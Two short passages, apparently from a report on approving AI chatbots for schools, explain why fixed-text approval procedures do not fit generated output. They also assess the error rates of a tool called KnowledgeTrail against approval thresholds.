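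But the procedure was designed for fixed texts. A publisher must get the board's approval before changing approved content, and the public gets at least 30 days to see the proposed changes. If a chatbot writes a new paragraph for every pupil, those paragraphs can't go through that process, so a school can only approve a specific version of the chatbot and its instructions, based on a sample of its output.

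KnowledgeTrail's relationship paragraphs would not meet any of the three thresholds in the table. If only a quarter of the faulty ones contained a serious error, the serious-error rate would still be a little over 3%, too high even for a handout that a teacher checks first. The study was also too small to show that the tool was good enough, because the true error rate could still have been about 5% if all 61 paragraphs had been perfect.
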